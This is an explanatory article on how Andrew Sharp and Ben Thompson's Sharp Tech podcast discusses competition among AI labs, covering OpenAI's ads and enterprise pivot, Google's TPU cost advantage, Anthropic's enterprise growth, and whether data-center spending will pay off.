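# Andrew Sharp on competition between AI labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta's open models

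## Who is Andrew Sharp, and how does his podcast discuss AI companies?

Andrew Sharp is a writer and podcaster in Washington, D.C. Since 2022 he has hosted Sharp Tech, a podcast about the technology business on which he questions Ben Thompson, the analyst who writes the newsletter Stratechery. A good part of the show now concerns the frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta comes up almost as often. The two men repeatedly discuss whether any lab has an advantage that its rivals can't copy, whether labs should sell to consumers or to businesses, whether companies will recoup their spending on chips and data centers, and what Meta gained by giving away its Llama models.

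Sharp was a sports journalist before he covered technology. He writes in *About Andrew Sharp* that he started at SB Nation and Vox Media, moved to Grantland and ESPN, and then covered the NBA for Sports Illustrated for four years. He attended Georgetown's law school while at the magazine, practiced law for two years, and returned to journalism in 2022 to host Sharp Tech. Thompson writes in *Stratechery Plus Adds Greatest Of All Talk* that he was a devoted listener of the basketball podcast Sharp hosted with Ben Golliver, and that he and Sharp became friends. When a new owner laid off half the staff of Sports Illustrated, including Sharp, Thompson pushed Sharp and Golliver to start their own paid show. Sharp's account of his career mentions no training in engineering or finance, and the podcast makes use of that.

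All of his current work is part of one subscription, Stratechery Plus. Besides Sharp Tech, he hosts Sharp China with Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, and still discusses basketball with Golliver on Greatest of All Talk. In October 2025 Stratechery added his weekly column, Sharp Text. The column covers a wide range of subjects, and its November 2026 titles on Thompson's topic page *AI* include "Jensen Huang Was Always Going to Lose", which names the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and "Wizards Groundhog Day".

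Sharp's views are easiest to separate from Thompson's in his signed writing. In April 2026 the New Yorker published a 16,000-word profile of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Sharp opened that week's column with it, under the title "Hormuz, Rushmore and a Sam Altman Story That Missed the Story". In the weekly letter that he and Thompson send to readers, Sharp wrote that the profile exhaustively repeated questions people had asked about Altman for more than a decade. He called it "a well-written Wikipedia entry" with its conclusion settled in advance. He said it left out "more dramatic questions than whether Sam Altman is a good person", a fault he found in too much technology coverage. Sharp doesn't name those questions in the letter, so it shows what bores him more clearly than what he thinks about OpenAI. One could also object that Altman's character matters to the company because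 he decides what OpenAI builds and how much it borrows. Still, Sharp's preference fits the podcast, where the discussion is mostly about incentives and business models.

### How an episode works

Sharp and Thompson bill their podcast, *Sharp Tech with Ben Thompson*, as "Hosted by Andrew Sharp with Ben Thompson". Sharp opens the show, chooses what comes first, reads out the news and asks the questions. Thompson usually supplies the main argument, often one he has published that week. The second half is usually mail. On December 5, 2025, according to the show notes, they began with the "Code Red" that Altman had declared at OpenAI in response to Google's Gemini 3 model, moved to a design executive leaving Apple for Meta, and then took letters on Amazon's AI chips, Substack and how to defend the tech industry at Thanksgiving dinner.

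Sharp knowingly asks questions as an outsider. In *Meta's Maddening Messaging* (2026), a Sharp Tech clip from July, he introduced one as "probably a stupid normie question", meaning one from an ordinary person with no special interest in the subject. He also sometimes asks Thompson to argue against one of Thompson's own articles. This is useful to listeners but makes Sharp awkward to quote, because he may not hold the bearish view he asks to hear.

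In the free preview of Sharp Tech's *(Preview) Meta's Plans to Spend $135 Billion, The 'AI Bubble' Bubble?* (2026), Sharp asked one neutral question about Meta and another that hinted at his own view. He first read a Bloomberg report that Meta expected to spend between $115 billion and $135 billion on long-lived assets in 2026, and asked why investors liked the news after growing squeamish about $72 billion the year before. He then read a letter from a listener named Adam, who wondered whether Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, should accept that his company is a set of apps. Sharp said the letter matched some of his own skepticism, and asked what Thompson thought.

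A few minutes later, Sharp said that in his own view Meta's AI strategy looked like a business "sketched on the back of a napkin". Thompson replied that this gave Meta too much credit, since the strategy didn't look like a business at all. But he then defended it, arguing that if AI changes computing as much as the smartphone did, Meta will need the infrastructure in place before anyone knows what the products are. Sharp asked what the product was and why it would be any different from what the leading companies already sold. He also called it speculative to assume, as Meta seemed to, that none of its present advantages would count in a future dominated by AI. Thompson disagreed again, saying that today's AI already helps Meta's business.

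Sharp returned to his objection after Thompson had answered it, which is better evidence of his own view than the phrasing of the last question. When he reads a letter, takes the answer and moves on, there is little reason to think he shares the letter's view.

### What the public can check

Most of the show is for subscribers. Thompson (2022) announced it in *Sharp Tech and Stratechery Plus*, with plans for one free episode a week and one paid episode based on listeners' questions. The bundle was $12 a month. By December 2025 the price was $15, and free episodes had become less regular. The podcast app Metacast lists thirty episodes from January to early May 2025. Eight run for an hour or more, and the other 22 are previews of nine to sixteen minutes that typically stop while Thompson is still discussing the first topic.

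For the rest, there are only episode notes, which list topics without conclusions. A line such as "why the missed ads opportunity is becoming more acute" at least indicates a direction, but "Questions about Meta's AI spending" leaves unclear who doubted what.

Software-generated transcripts exist for a few episodes. The site StationLM lists 289 episodes of Sharp Tech and has analyzed five. Its transcripts run the two voices together without names and sometimes drop words or figures. Another site, ceointerviews.ai, adds names, but they can be wrong. In its version of Sharp Tech's *Google's AI Spending and a Bubble Temperature Check* (2026), the speaker labeled "Ben Thompson" reads out letters about "Ben's Google commentary", while an unnamed "Interviewer" delivers the long analysis. The labels are plainly reversed for much of that clip, but they are mostly right in the site's July clip about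 Meta.

A careful reader can often tell who is speaking. The person who says "I'm Andrew Sharp", reads the mail and refers to "your daily update" is Sharp. The one who says "I wrote this two years ago" is nearly always Thompson. A passage without such clues is best credited to the conversation rather than to either man. Signed articles are stronger evidence than anything in the conversations, and this makes Thompson's views better documented, because he publishes several times a week, mostly on technology.

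In *Presented by Stripe*, Thompson (2026) announced on October 21, 2026, that the payments company Stripe had become Stratechery's exclusive sponsor. Stripe's sponsorship appears on Sharp Tech's cover art, in an acknowledgment at the start of the podcast and in an ad at the end. Sharp and Thompson also discuss Stripe's ad topic of the week in a separate segment. That week, Thompson also said the podcast would become a video show recorded in person, with Sharp flying to Wisconsin every week when possible (quoted by the blogger Manton Reece, 2026).

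Thompson was unusually blunt about the conflict. His ethics policy now states that he does not claim to be objective about Stripe, that his contract gives him full editorial independence, and that he will disclose the relationship wherever it may be relevant. He added that he had never been objective about the company. Its billing software made his subscription business possible, his own access-management product runs on it, and its founders, Patrick and John Collison, are friends. He had handled this by writing about Stripe less.

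The new paragraph in the policy covers Stripe and financial technology, but the contract is also relevant to the coverage of AI. Thompson wrote that Stripe works with companies across the economy, particularly in AI, and that he looks forward to using what it learns from them. Any Stripe statistic about AI companies' sales cited on the show would therefore come from the sponsor. The episodes from 2025 and the first half of 2026 were made before the contract but after the friendship began. Sharp discloses that he owns index funds and no individual stocks, and that he has advised relatives who are invested in a critical minerals business.

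### The terms they use

Sharp and Thompson assume their listeners know a few business terms. A moat is an advantage that rivals can't easily copy, which lets a company keep its customers and profits. A railroad has one because a competitor would need years and a fortune to lay a second line. Having the best product isn't a moat if a rival can release a better one within a month.

Compute is their word for the chips, data centers and electricity that AI runs on. Labs need it to train models and for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Most spending on compute is capital spending, or capex, which buys assets that last several years. The company spends the cash upfront, but accountants spread the cost over the asset's life, so it can report healthy profits in a year when nearly all its cash has gone into data centers. Hyperscalers are the companies that build on the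 largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta.

A model has open weights if anyone can download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, and run it on their own machines, usually under a license. Thompson tends to call these models "open source". He noted in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* in April 2026 that a model that is free to download is still not free to use, because somebody has to supply the compute.

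Thompson developed Aggregation Theory and uses it constantly. Before the internet, a company could dominate a market by controlling distribution, such as printing presses or shelf space. Online, it costs almost nothing to sign up one more person and send them a product. The company that users like best can therefore serve all of them, and suppliers have to accept its terms because it has the customers. Google and Facebook are the standard examples. Thompson never meant the theory to cover sales to businesses, which matters when the podcast discusses Anthropic.

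### Why one more answer costs money

All of this depends on marginal cost, the cost of serving one more user or request. Thompson gives the example of a factory that cost $1,000 and spends $10 on materials and labor for each widget. The owner will keep making widgets at any price above $10, even while losing money overall, because each sale helps recover the $1,000 already spent. On the internet, the marginal cost is close to zero.

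AI seems to break that pattern. A web server mostly sends out something that already exists, while a chatbot has to compute each answer afresh, running the model again for every fragment of a word. In an invented example, one more web page costs a thousandth of a cent to send, one more AI answer costs a cent, and each earns half a cent from advertising. A million extra page views then cost $10 and bring in $5,000. A million extra answers also bring in $5,000 but cost $10,000, so the chatbot loses more money as its use grows. If the model first "reasons" at length and produces ten times as much text per answer, the loss on those million answers rises from $5,000 to $95,000.

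In January 2025, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, Doug O'Laughlin, who writes the newsletter Fabricated Knowledge, argued that marginal costs were back and the era of Aggregation Theory was over. Sharp and Thompson took this up straight after the holidays, in Sharp Tech's *(Preview) What AI Could Mean for Aggregation Theory, o3 and Moore's Law* (2025). The episode notes list "the return of marginal costs for hyperscalers" as a topic, and the episode's reading list links to O'Laughlin's outlook for the year. It was an obvious challenge to put to Thompson, since he is best known for Aggregation Theory. The notes don't include his answer.

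Thompson answered in print fifteen months later, in the April 2026 article. He thinks O'Laughlin has identified a real limit but misnamed it. Chips are a fixed cost, electricity is small beside them, and nobody who owns AI chips leaves them idle to save on power. The real cost of an answer is the value of whatever else the chips could have been doing, which economists call opportunity cost. In the invented example, if a business customer would have paid three cents for the computing time that went into a half-cent answer, the free user has cost the lab three cents. Thompson's real example was Microsoft, whose chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors that growth at Azure, its cloud business, would have topped 40 percent if Azure had received all the AI chips that came online in the previous two quarters. Microsoft had kept some for its own products and research.

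The distinction is sound for a company that already has plenty of chips. It holds less well for one that must rent more capacity each time demand rises, because extra users then raise its costs. Thompson concedes that Anthropic may end up paying a lot for compute this way. He also agrees with O'Laughlin that AI companies can't assume they can serve everybody. He expects the shortage to end eventually, but in April he thought that day was "further away than ever".

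Nathan Lambert was less worried about ordinary chatbot use. In Interconnects' *Where inference-time scaling pushes the market for AI companies*, he expected the cost of an average ChatGPT query to fall very close to zero. Advertising would then make the service extremely profitable, and Aggregation Theory would apply much as before. That could well happen without relieving the shortage, because agents (AI programs that work through long tasks without a person prompting each step) use far more computing power than chats, and businesses will pay for them.

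## Do OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have advantages that rivals cannot copy?

The answer depends a lot on who is buying. In April, Hoffman (2026) pointed out in *AI is testing the oldest debate in business* that OpenAI makes most of its money from consumers, while Anthropic sells mostly to big businesses. But OpenAI has also pursued businesses with its coding tool, Codex, and Anthropic has pursued consumers with a Super Bowl ad.

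People who have used ChatGPT for two years will probably keep using it without comparing it with alternatives, but they may never pay for it. Companies will pay a lot for software that saves them money, but they will compare their options. *OpenAI's Dilemma*, by MBI Deep Dives, argues that consumers change their habits very slowly, while businesses can switch as soon as the return makes sense. So OpenAI needs a way to earn money from people who won't pay, and Anthropic needs a reason for customers to stay when someone releases a better or cheaper model. Google sells to both groups and can subsidize its AI products with profits from search.

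### ChatGPT's users, and the ads OpenAI put off

The best argument for OpenAI is that people are used to ChatGPT. The Information reported that ChatGPT had 800 million users a week when Google reported 650 million a month for Gemini. The gap is wider than those figures suggest, because someone who opens Gemini once a month counts toward Google's total. OpenAI has strengthened the habit with memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Someone who has spent months teaching it their preferences would have to start again elsewhere. Still, habit won't protect a product from a much better alternative, and it's worth little if the company can't make money from it.

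OpenAI never planned to be a consumer company. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, published in March 2025, Altman recalled that copywriting was the only real business anyone had built on GPT-3, and that most of his colleagues didn't expect much from ChatGPT. Ben Thompson suggested to him that people who had joined a research lab never signed up to make a consumer product, and could have worked at Facebook if they had wanted to. Sharp and Thompson discussed the interview in Sharp Tech's *Deep Research and OpenAI's Business Model, A Counterpoint on White Collar Concerns* (2025), including OpenAI's "allergy" to advertising.

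Thompson argues for ads because most people put off paying for a subscription as long as they can. A lab that relies on subscriptions must therefore limit its free product or lose money on it. Advertising lets the lab give everyone the good version. More use attracts more advertisers, their money improves the product, and advertisers pay for any price increases. ScreenApp's *OpenAI's Code Red and the AI Race*, an automatic summary of the free preview from December 5, 2025, attributes roughly this argument to him, with Google Search and Meta as the models to follow. An ad business also takes years to build, so a lab has reason to start before it faces a serious rival.

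After Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Altman declared a Code Red to make OpenAI concentrate on ChatGPT. He delayed advertising, among other things, according to a headline from The Information on the reading list for Sharp Tech's *OpenAI Declares a 'Code Red,' Alan Dye Leaves Apple for Meta* (2025). In the weekly letter he writes with Sharp, Thompson said he had believed for three years that he was watching the birth of the next great consumer technology company. He now saw good reason to fear that Google would beat OpenAI as it had beaten Yahoo, Microsoft and BlackBerry. He still wanted to believe that OpenAI could be an Aggregator, but it lacked the business model, "and that may be fatal".

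Sharp was calmer and thought the Code Red was probably healthy. He noted that ChatGPT was the one AI product that everyone he knew used and liked. The preview also included letters from two listeners about timing. Paul compared ChatGPT with YouTube and Facebook, which were already mature in their markets when they relied on ads. Aaron suggested that Google could wait for OpenAI's ads to annoy people and then pick up its users. Thompson agreed that Google could use its search revenue to subsidize AI and drive out competitors, and said that ads would now make ChatGPT worse at a critical time. He regretted not having pushed harder for ads earlier.

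That is an awkward position, since OpenAI can't go back to 2023. Paul's comparison also points to another weakness, because people put up with ads on Facebook to be with their friends, and ChatGPT doesn't connect friends in the same way. OpenAI was trying to change this and had just announced group chats. In that November's letter from Sharp and Thompson, Thompson wrote that he had long requested the feature. The podcast's Thanksgiving mailbag included what the notes call "a hater's question" about whether group chats were useful.

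OpenAI did turn to ads, but Thompson disliked its choice of contextual ads, which relate to the conversation on the screen. He discussed them in January 2026 with John Collison of Stripe, which later became his sponsor, in *An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison*. According to ATXP's *Ben Thompson on OpenAI, Commerce, and Ads*, he worried that a user who sees a related ad will begin to doubt the answer. He preferred Meta's approach, which chooses ads based on what the company knows about the person. For a chatbot, that would mean profiling people from their private conversations, and I doubt many users would find that more reassuring.

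OpenAI might also gain a lasting advantage by becoming a platform on which other companies build products. It introduced apps inside ChatGPT in October 2025. According to the notes from Sharp Tech, Sharp and Thompson explained the plan that week by comparing it to Windows, Apple and WeChat, the Chinese messaging app that also runs other companies' services. Windows lasted because its users attracted developers, whose software kept those users on the system. This effect protects ChatGPT less, because moving a program to a second operating system used to mean rewriting much of it, while a hotel chain that lets ChatGPT book its rooms can let Gemini do so with little extra work.

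Large companies can also refuse to take part, as Amazon did when it blocked Muse, Meta's AI agent, in September 2026. Thompson wrote in Stratechery that month that agents were "tech's biggest prize" and that Meta had the chance to own the consumer side. OpenAI had evidently not secured that position, even though ChatGPT had been out for nearly four years.

The podcast returned to OpenAI's strengths two weeks after the Code Red, in an episode whose notes listed "a reminder of OpenAI's strategic advantages vs. Google". The episode also covered ChatGPT's new image tool and Disney's deal with Sora, OpenAI's video app. One such advantage may be that companies wary of Google have a reason to help its main rival, as the Disney deal suggests. But OpenAI was shutting Sora down by the end of March, according to a post by the technology writer Om Malik quoted in Reece (2026).

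### Did OpenAI's turn to business contradict Thompson's advice?

Malik thought OpenAI was quietly pivoting to developers and business users because Anthropic was "eating their lunch" there. Reece wasn't convinced it was a pivot, since OpenAI still planned to release a consumer device within a year. Sharp and Thompson had already discussed the change on March 19, in Sharp Tech's *OpenAI’s Enterprise Pivot, The Rise of Agents and Bubble Counterpoints* (2026), after news that OpenAI would give up its "side quests". In the second week of April, the podcast featured a video on why the pivot made sense.

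In March they cited Dropbox and the Microsoft of the 1980s as precedents. Hundreds of millions of people signed up for Dropbox, but most never paid, so the company had to seek business customers. Many people who used Microsoft's software at work later bought it for their homes. If Microsoft is the right comparison, AI companies may win consumers in the long run through their employers. OpenAI says its consumer business has helped its business sales instead. In *The next phase of enterprise AI*, its chief revenue officer, Dresser (2026), described the growth in those sales as "building on our consumer strength". Business customers by then supplied more than 40 percent of revenue, and OpenAI expected them to match consumers by the end of the year, according to AI Native Landscape's *OpenAI's Enterprise Pivot*.

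Thompson had recommended otherwise. In an Update that Reece (2025) quoted during the Code Red, he wrote that for years he had wanted OpenAI to "give up their enterprise business and focus on ChatGPT", but had "eventually conceded on this point". On the podcast three days later, if ScreenApp's summary is right, he still called OpenAI's API business, which charges other companies to use its models, a distraction. By April he had clearly reversed that part of his advice.

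He had decent grounds for it. With chips scarce and businesses paying for agents, free users had become expensive to serve. A mature ad business might have justified serving them anyway, but OpenAI didn't have one, so it made sense to sell the compute to companies. He gave the new advice partly because OpenAI had ignored his earlier advice.

Thompson's complaint about focus has held up better than his complaint about enterprise. In the April letter that featured the video, Thompson and Sharp also reported that OpenAI had bought TBPN, a technology talk show. Thompson said the purchase made "no sense". In July OpenAI remade Codex as the new ChatGPT, and he asked in Stratechery whether the company was abandoning the chat category it had pioneered. He found the product OpenAI showed developers in September "pretty confusing", although he thought there was more vision behind it than it seemed.

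OpenAI's revenue doesn't yet show that either strategy is right. The share from businesses would rise if companies were buying much more, but it would also rise if OpenAI's consumer revenue had stalled because it lacked ads.

### How Google's chips lower the cost of an answer

Two weeks before the Code Red, Sharp and Thompson devoted much of Sharp Tech's *Google Starts Dancing, The Winners and Losers of Gemini Week* (2025) to Gemini 3. They discussed its excellent benchmark results and why TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs for itself, give the company a "sustainable cost advantage". Most labs run their models on Nvidia chips, whose price includes a large profit that Google mostly avoids paying.

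To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI chip costs $10,000 to make and Nvidia sells it for $40,000. Power, buildings and networking add $20,000 over the chip's life, during which it produces ten million answers. A lab that buys the chip pays 0.6 cents per answer. Google also pays $10,000 to manufacture its own chip and $20,000 to run it, plus $2,000 for design if it spreads a $2 billion design cost over a million chips. Even if Google's chip is slower and produces only eight million answers, each costs 0.4 cents, a third less.

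If Google needed only 100,000 chips, the cost of designing them would add $20,000 to each, and an answer would cost Google slightly more than it costs the Nvidia buyer. A small lab can't copy Google's advantage because it depends on scale. Google can use a million chips because it has search, YouTube and a cloud business to run on them.

A large lab may be able to copy Google's advantage of having its own chips. The late August notes from Sharp and Thompson (2026) call OpenAI's chip, jalapeño, "surprisingly impressive". Nvidia could also respond to Google's TPUs by accepting a smaller profit. And Google weakens its own advantage when it lets competitors use TPUs. Anthropic uses them, and in The Information's *Google Battles Nvidia with TPUs and OpenAI With Pretraining, Automating Wall Street* (2025), Erin Woo described Google's efforts to get them into the data centers of companies such as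 Meta.

Once outside companies will pay well for TPUs, Google gives up that revenue whenever it uses one for Gemini. Google still makes money from its chips, but as a supplier, and Gemini's answers are no longer cheap when the lost revenue is counted. Thompson seems to have noticed something like this in Google's accounts. He wrote in Stratechery in May that Wall Street loved Google's results because its investments were now paying off, and added that "it might be all Anthropic".

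Sharp's verdict on Gemini 3 has held up well. He wrote in the November letter that, contrary to many anonymous accounts on X, its gains weren't "necessarily a death knell for Nvidia or OpenAI", even if Google was evidently a capable competitor. In *Six Questions on Frontier AI Labs, Messaging AI to a Skeptical Public* (April 2026), a listener asked about Gemini's "quiet few months". In September, when the argument had moved to shopping agents, Thompson asked where Google was. Cheap answers help Google only if it puts them into products that people want. Google can still succeed if it is late, though. As Thompson pointed out during the Code Red, it wasn't first in search, smartphones or browsers either.

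### Why businesses might stay with Anthropic

Anthropic's sales seemed to take off in early 2026, when Thompson wrote that its enterprise business was "reaching escape velocity". In the April 10 episode he argued that the business had been on the same exponential curve for nearly two years and that everyone had missed the early part. Early growth is easy to miss because the dollar amounts are small. A hypothetical business that grows eightfold a year from $100 million adds $700 million in its first year and $5.6 billion in its second. Growth over nearly two years is unlikely to be the result of one lucky quarter, but it doesn't show that customers will stay.

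One possible advantage is integration, which the March 19 episode raised as a question about both Anthropic and OpenAI. A lab can build its model together with the software that gives the model files, tools and instructions, and adapt each to the other. A rival with an equally good model may then still have a worse agent. Customers' employees also get used to working with the lab's agent. It is hard to judge how long these advantages last, because programmers like trying new tools and a good agent can help move a company to its replacement.

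A lab's biggest customers may build their own models instead of switching to a rival. Thompson said in Sharp Tech's *Meta and Its Messaging Problem, The XBOX Reset* (2026) that Meta was reportedly Anthropic's largest customer, spending billions of dollars a year, and that Meta should probably do coding for itself. Meta had just released a cheap coding model.

The April 10 episode also covered Mythos, a model that Anthropic had announced that week and said it couldn't safely release, and how withholding it helped the company commercially. Thompson saw reason for cynicism, given Anthropic's history, but wrote that people forget the wolf does come at the end of "The Boy Who Cried Wolf." Safety and business could both have favored the decision. Anthropic was short of chips, and a public release would have used them to serve many people who paid little. Withholding the model also kept rivals from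 training their own models on its answers. Describing it as too powerful to release was also good advertising for the models Anthropic did sell.

Anthropic may have gained something from keeping Mythos private, but it didn't keep it private for long. In June it released two versions of its new generation of models, Fable and Mythos. According to Sherwood News, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic days later to cut off all foreign nationals, and the company disabled both models for everyone. In his summary in Stratechery, Thompson said he thought the administration was very likely wrong but held Anthropic ultimately responsible. The shutdown gave any company that had rebuilt its work around Fable a strong reason to keep a second supplier. By November Fable was generally available again, and organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos, the same underlying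 model with fewer restrictions.

The April episode also covered the threat to Microsoft, which charges companies for each employee who uses Office. If an agent writes the report and fills in the spreadsheet, the employer may care more about the agent than about Word or Excel, and may pay for fewer Office users. This hadn't visibly hurt Microsoft by the summer. It announced a new business model for agents in the spring, and in August Thompson called its earnings compelling, citing lower costs and a clearer strategy. In June he had noted that Microsoft had a strong incentive to use Chinese models, which would leave less for Anthropic.

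### What falling prices do to a lead

Gemini 3 led in nearly every area when Google released it in November 2025. Five months later, Thompson wrote in the April letter that Anthropic undoubtedly had the most powerful model in the world, and that the industry seemed to have a new leader every few months. A lead that changes hands this often gives a lab little protection from rivals, and even less if matching last year's leader keeps getting cheaper.

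Suppose the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls tenfold a year. A task that costs a business $10 with Anthropic's best model would then cost $1 a year later, quite possibly from another supplier. Anthropic keeps that customer at close to the old price only if its newest model does something worth the difference. Google's chip advantage holds up better because its costs fall along with everyone else's, so it stays a third cheaper in the example above. But the saving per answer shrinks from 0.2 cents to 0.02 cents, so Google must serve ten times as many answers to save the same amount.

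Thompson has wavered on how well the labs can withstand competition. In July he wrote that they would be fine despite cheap Chinese models. He also said on the podcast that it was "still not clear" whether they would earn a return, then added, "It's getting pretty clear." In October, after reading the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, he wrote in Stratechery that the core business was very profitable but that competition might "eat all of the profits".

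In April a listener wrote in to ask whether the shortage of compute should lead the labs to raise prices. The question suggests a better test of a lab's advantages than any ranking, because a company with a real moat can raise prices without losing many customers. In September Sharp and Thompson were still discussing the "astounding value" of a professional subscription to Anthropic or OpenAI. Subscribers who think they are getting a bargain might well pay more, but the first lab to raise its price would run a considerable risk of losing them to the other.

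## Will the spending on data centers and chips pay off?

So far the spending has paid off for Anthropic, whose customers pay far more for answers than the answers cost to produce. But Anthropic has promised its suppliers at least $475 billion, and many of its customers can leave at short notice. Sharp and Thompson have been discussing bets like this since January 2025, when the worry was that companies would build too many data centers. By the spring of 2026 the labs couldn't get as many as they needed.

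### Would cheaper models need fewer chips?

On January 21, 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centers over four years. OpenAI's revenue the year before had been under $4 billion. Two days later, Sharp and Thompson discussed the plan in their 200th episode. The episode's notes on Metacast list "the risks inherent to Stargate investments" and the reasons for its corporate structure. The basic risk is that the owners have to order chips and raise money long before they know how much demand there will be.

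Within days the plan looked riskier. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had reported spending about $5.6 million on the final training run of a model that came close to the best American ones, and on January 27 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. That day's episode examined what models cost to develop. DeepSeek's figure left out the cost of its earlier research and experiments, so it understated the full cost of catching up.

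Sharp and Thompson returned to DeepSeek on January 30 to answer listeners' emails. They discussed a comparison of DeepSeek to the Oakland A's and Big Tech to the Boston Red Sox. The A's, a baseball team with little money, won by finding undervalued players, and the Red Sox later used similar methods with far more money. If the comparison holds, the American companies will copy DeepSeek's methods and still want all their chips.

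The same episode covered future demand for compute, which depends on how much more people use AI when it gets cheaper. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips that handle a million tasks a day at $1 each. A new model then needs a tenth of the computing per task, and the price falls to 10 cents. If customers now want five million tasks a day, the company needs only 500 chips and its revenue halves. If they want 20 million, it needs 2,000 chips and its revenue doubles. The company needs more chips only if use grows more than tenfold. Economists call an increase in total use caused by greater efficiency the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

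Anthropic's experience looks like the second case. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly 15 times as high as a year earlier, while its spending on computing was four times as high, according to 许 in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, a Chinese account of a discussion at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Each dollar spent on computing brought in much more revenue than before, and Anthropic still wanted more computing. But Anthropic is only one lab, and it may have taken some of that growth from rivals.

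### Six questions about a bubble

The September 26, 2025 episode of Sharp Tech took up "six questions about the AI bubble", according to the podcast's notes. One concerned Nvidia, which had just announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, one of the biggest users of its chips. If Nvidia invests $10 billion and OpenAI spends it all on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia reports $10 billion of sales and owns some OpenAI stock. This works well if OpenAI's customers eventually pay for the computing, but otherwise orders for Nvidia's chips and the value of its OpenAI stock will fall together.

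Another question was how Oracle's financing compared with that of the established cloud companies. Earlier that month, Oracle's stock had risen 36 percent in a day, adding $244 billion to its value, because of contracts that included a huge one with OpenAI. Microsoft, Google and Amazon could pay for most of their data centers out of profits, but Oracle had to borrow heavily and would owe interest even if its data centers went unused. Sharp and Thompson also discussed a "looming power crisis", which adds to the problem because chips that arrive before there is electricity to run them age without bringing in revenue.

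In early November OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might provide a "backstop" for the company's financing. She soon withdrew the word, and Altman said OpenAI didn't want government guarantees. The podcast's November 7 episode opened with her remark and Altman's recent comments on spending. By SemiAnalysis's figures, OpenAI then had about $1.4 trillion of commitments, 70 times its annualized revenue of $20 billion. With a guarantee, lenders would have charged less because taxpayers would have covered their losses, while OpenAI's investors would have kept the gains.

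### What would a bubble leave behind?

Thompson defends bubbles because they fund things that sensible investors wouldn't. A week before the backstop episode, he and Sharp had discussed Substrate, a startup trying to compete with TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips, and ASML, the leading maker of the machines that print them. The notes call its task "insane", and a bubbly market rewards people for attempting it. The usual precedent is the dot-com boom, when telecom companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than anyone needed. Many went bankrupt, and later internet companies used the cable cheaply.

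On November 7 the podcast included a letter from a listener who objected to this talk of benefits. The notes don't include his reasons, but there are at least two good ones. Fiber lasts for decades, while AI chips become outdated within a few years, so much of the spending may produce little of lasting use. And the people who pay for a bubble aren't always the ones who benefit later. The notes also mention a looming backlash over rising electricity prices.

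Thompson gave a fuller defense seven months later, in a June 2026 Sharp Tech clip. Sharp read a letter from Antonio, who asked what this bubble would leave behind, as the dot-com bubble left fiber, and suggested the models themselves. Thompson first named power plants, which companies were building everywhere, then rockets, memory factories and perhaps Intel's chip business. He said they were already reaping the benefits, "which is also another way of saying setting bombs all over the economy".

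That is a decent answer to the complaint about chips, because power plants last, but it doesn't help households with higher bills or lenders that financed the wrong company.

Sharp said things felt "pretty bubbly", though he was tired of people who had spent three years seizing on every sign of a bubble. But he also pointed to recent stories about companies cutting their AI budgets because they weren't seeing returns. Thompson thought the bubble would probably burst this way. Existing companies would decide that AI didn't work, and new ones built around it would slowly replace them. He may be right in the long run, but Oracle's loans could come due before those new companies have any money to spend on computing.

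A company that has overbuilt can't count on renting out the surplus. Mark Zuckerberg said in the spring that Meta would be willing to rent out its own. But Evans (2026) pointed out that if AI needs less capacity, everyone else will be "dumping their capacity onto the market too".

### From too much capacity to too little

By April 2026 Anthropic was short of compute and made a new deal for Google's TPUs. In their letter that week, Thompson and Sharp described a "natural partnership, particularly for Google". The financing was already in progress. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* traces nearly $50 billion of debt for the data centers that Anthropic had announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. About $35 billion of the debt was for TPU systems. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, agreed under certain conditions to support much of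 the financing if Anthropic stopped paying.

Broadcom thus took on part of the role Friar had imagined for the government. Its shareholders, rather than taxpayers, bear the risk, which seems fairer, but Broadcom would have to help cover Anthropic's payments just as it was losing Anthropic's business.

In May Anthropic also rented Colossus 1, a data center that had belonged to Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, before SpaceX absorbed the company. The price was about $15 billion a year for 300 megawatts, according to Stratechery's *The SpaceX IPO and Data Centers in Space*, where Thompson guessed that Anthropic would make three times the rent in revenue. SemiAnalysis later put Anthropic's revenue from running models at a little over $60 million per megawatt. If that is an annual figure, 300 megawatts would bring in about $18 billion, only about $3 billion more than the rent. Anthropic evidently needed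 the capacity badly, as did Google, which agreed to buy compute from SpaceX a few weeks later even though it designs its own chips.

SpaceX hoped to relieve the shortage by putting data centers in orbit. It was selling stock and seeking a $2 trillion valuation on $18.67 billion of annual revenue. Thompson called the sale "nuts" but was glad somebody was trying. He imagined each satellite as a single rack of chips. A large Starlink satellite uses up to about 25 kilowatts and an Nvidia rack up to 135, so SpaceX would need bigger solar panels and more than 200 square meters of radiators per rack to shed the heat. Thompson conceded that building on Earth is still cheaper and easier, all else being equal, even though sunlight is free.

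The plan therefore works only if demand exceeds what builders on the ground can supply. On the podcast, Thompson said that a company able to supply the extra compute when nobody else could might "make it up in volume", but he immediately added that this reasoning "should always make you worried and suspicious" (quoted in CEOInterviews' *Ben Thompson on compute demand*). His suspicion is reasonable, because selling more increases losses when each sale loses money. Volume helps SpaceX recover the cost of developing its rockets only if each satellite earns more than it costs to build and launch. He also noticed "a certain retrofitting of mission" (quoted in CEOInterviews' *Ben Thompson on SpaceX*), since SpaceX wasn't founded to run data centers.

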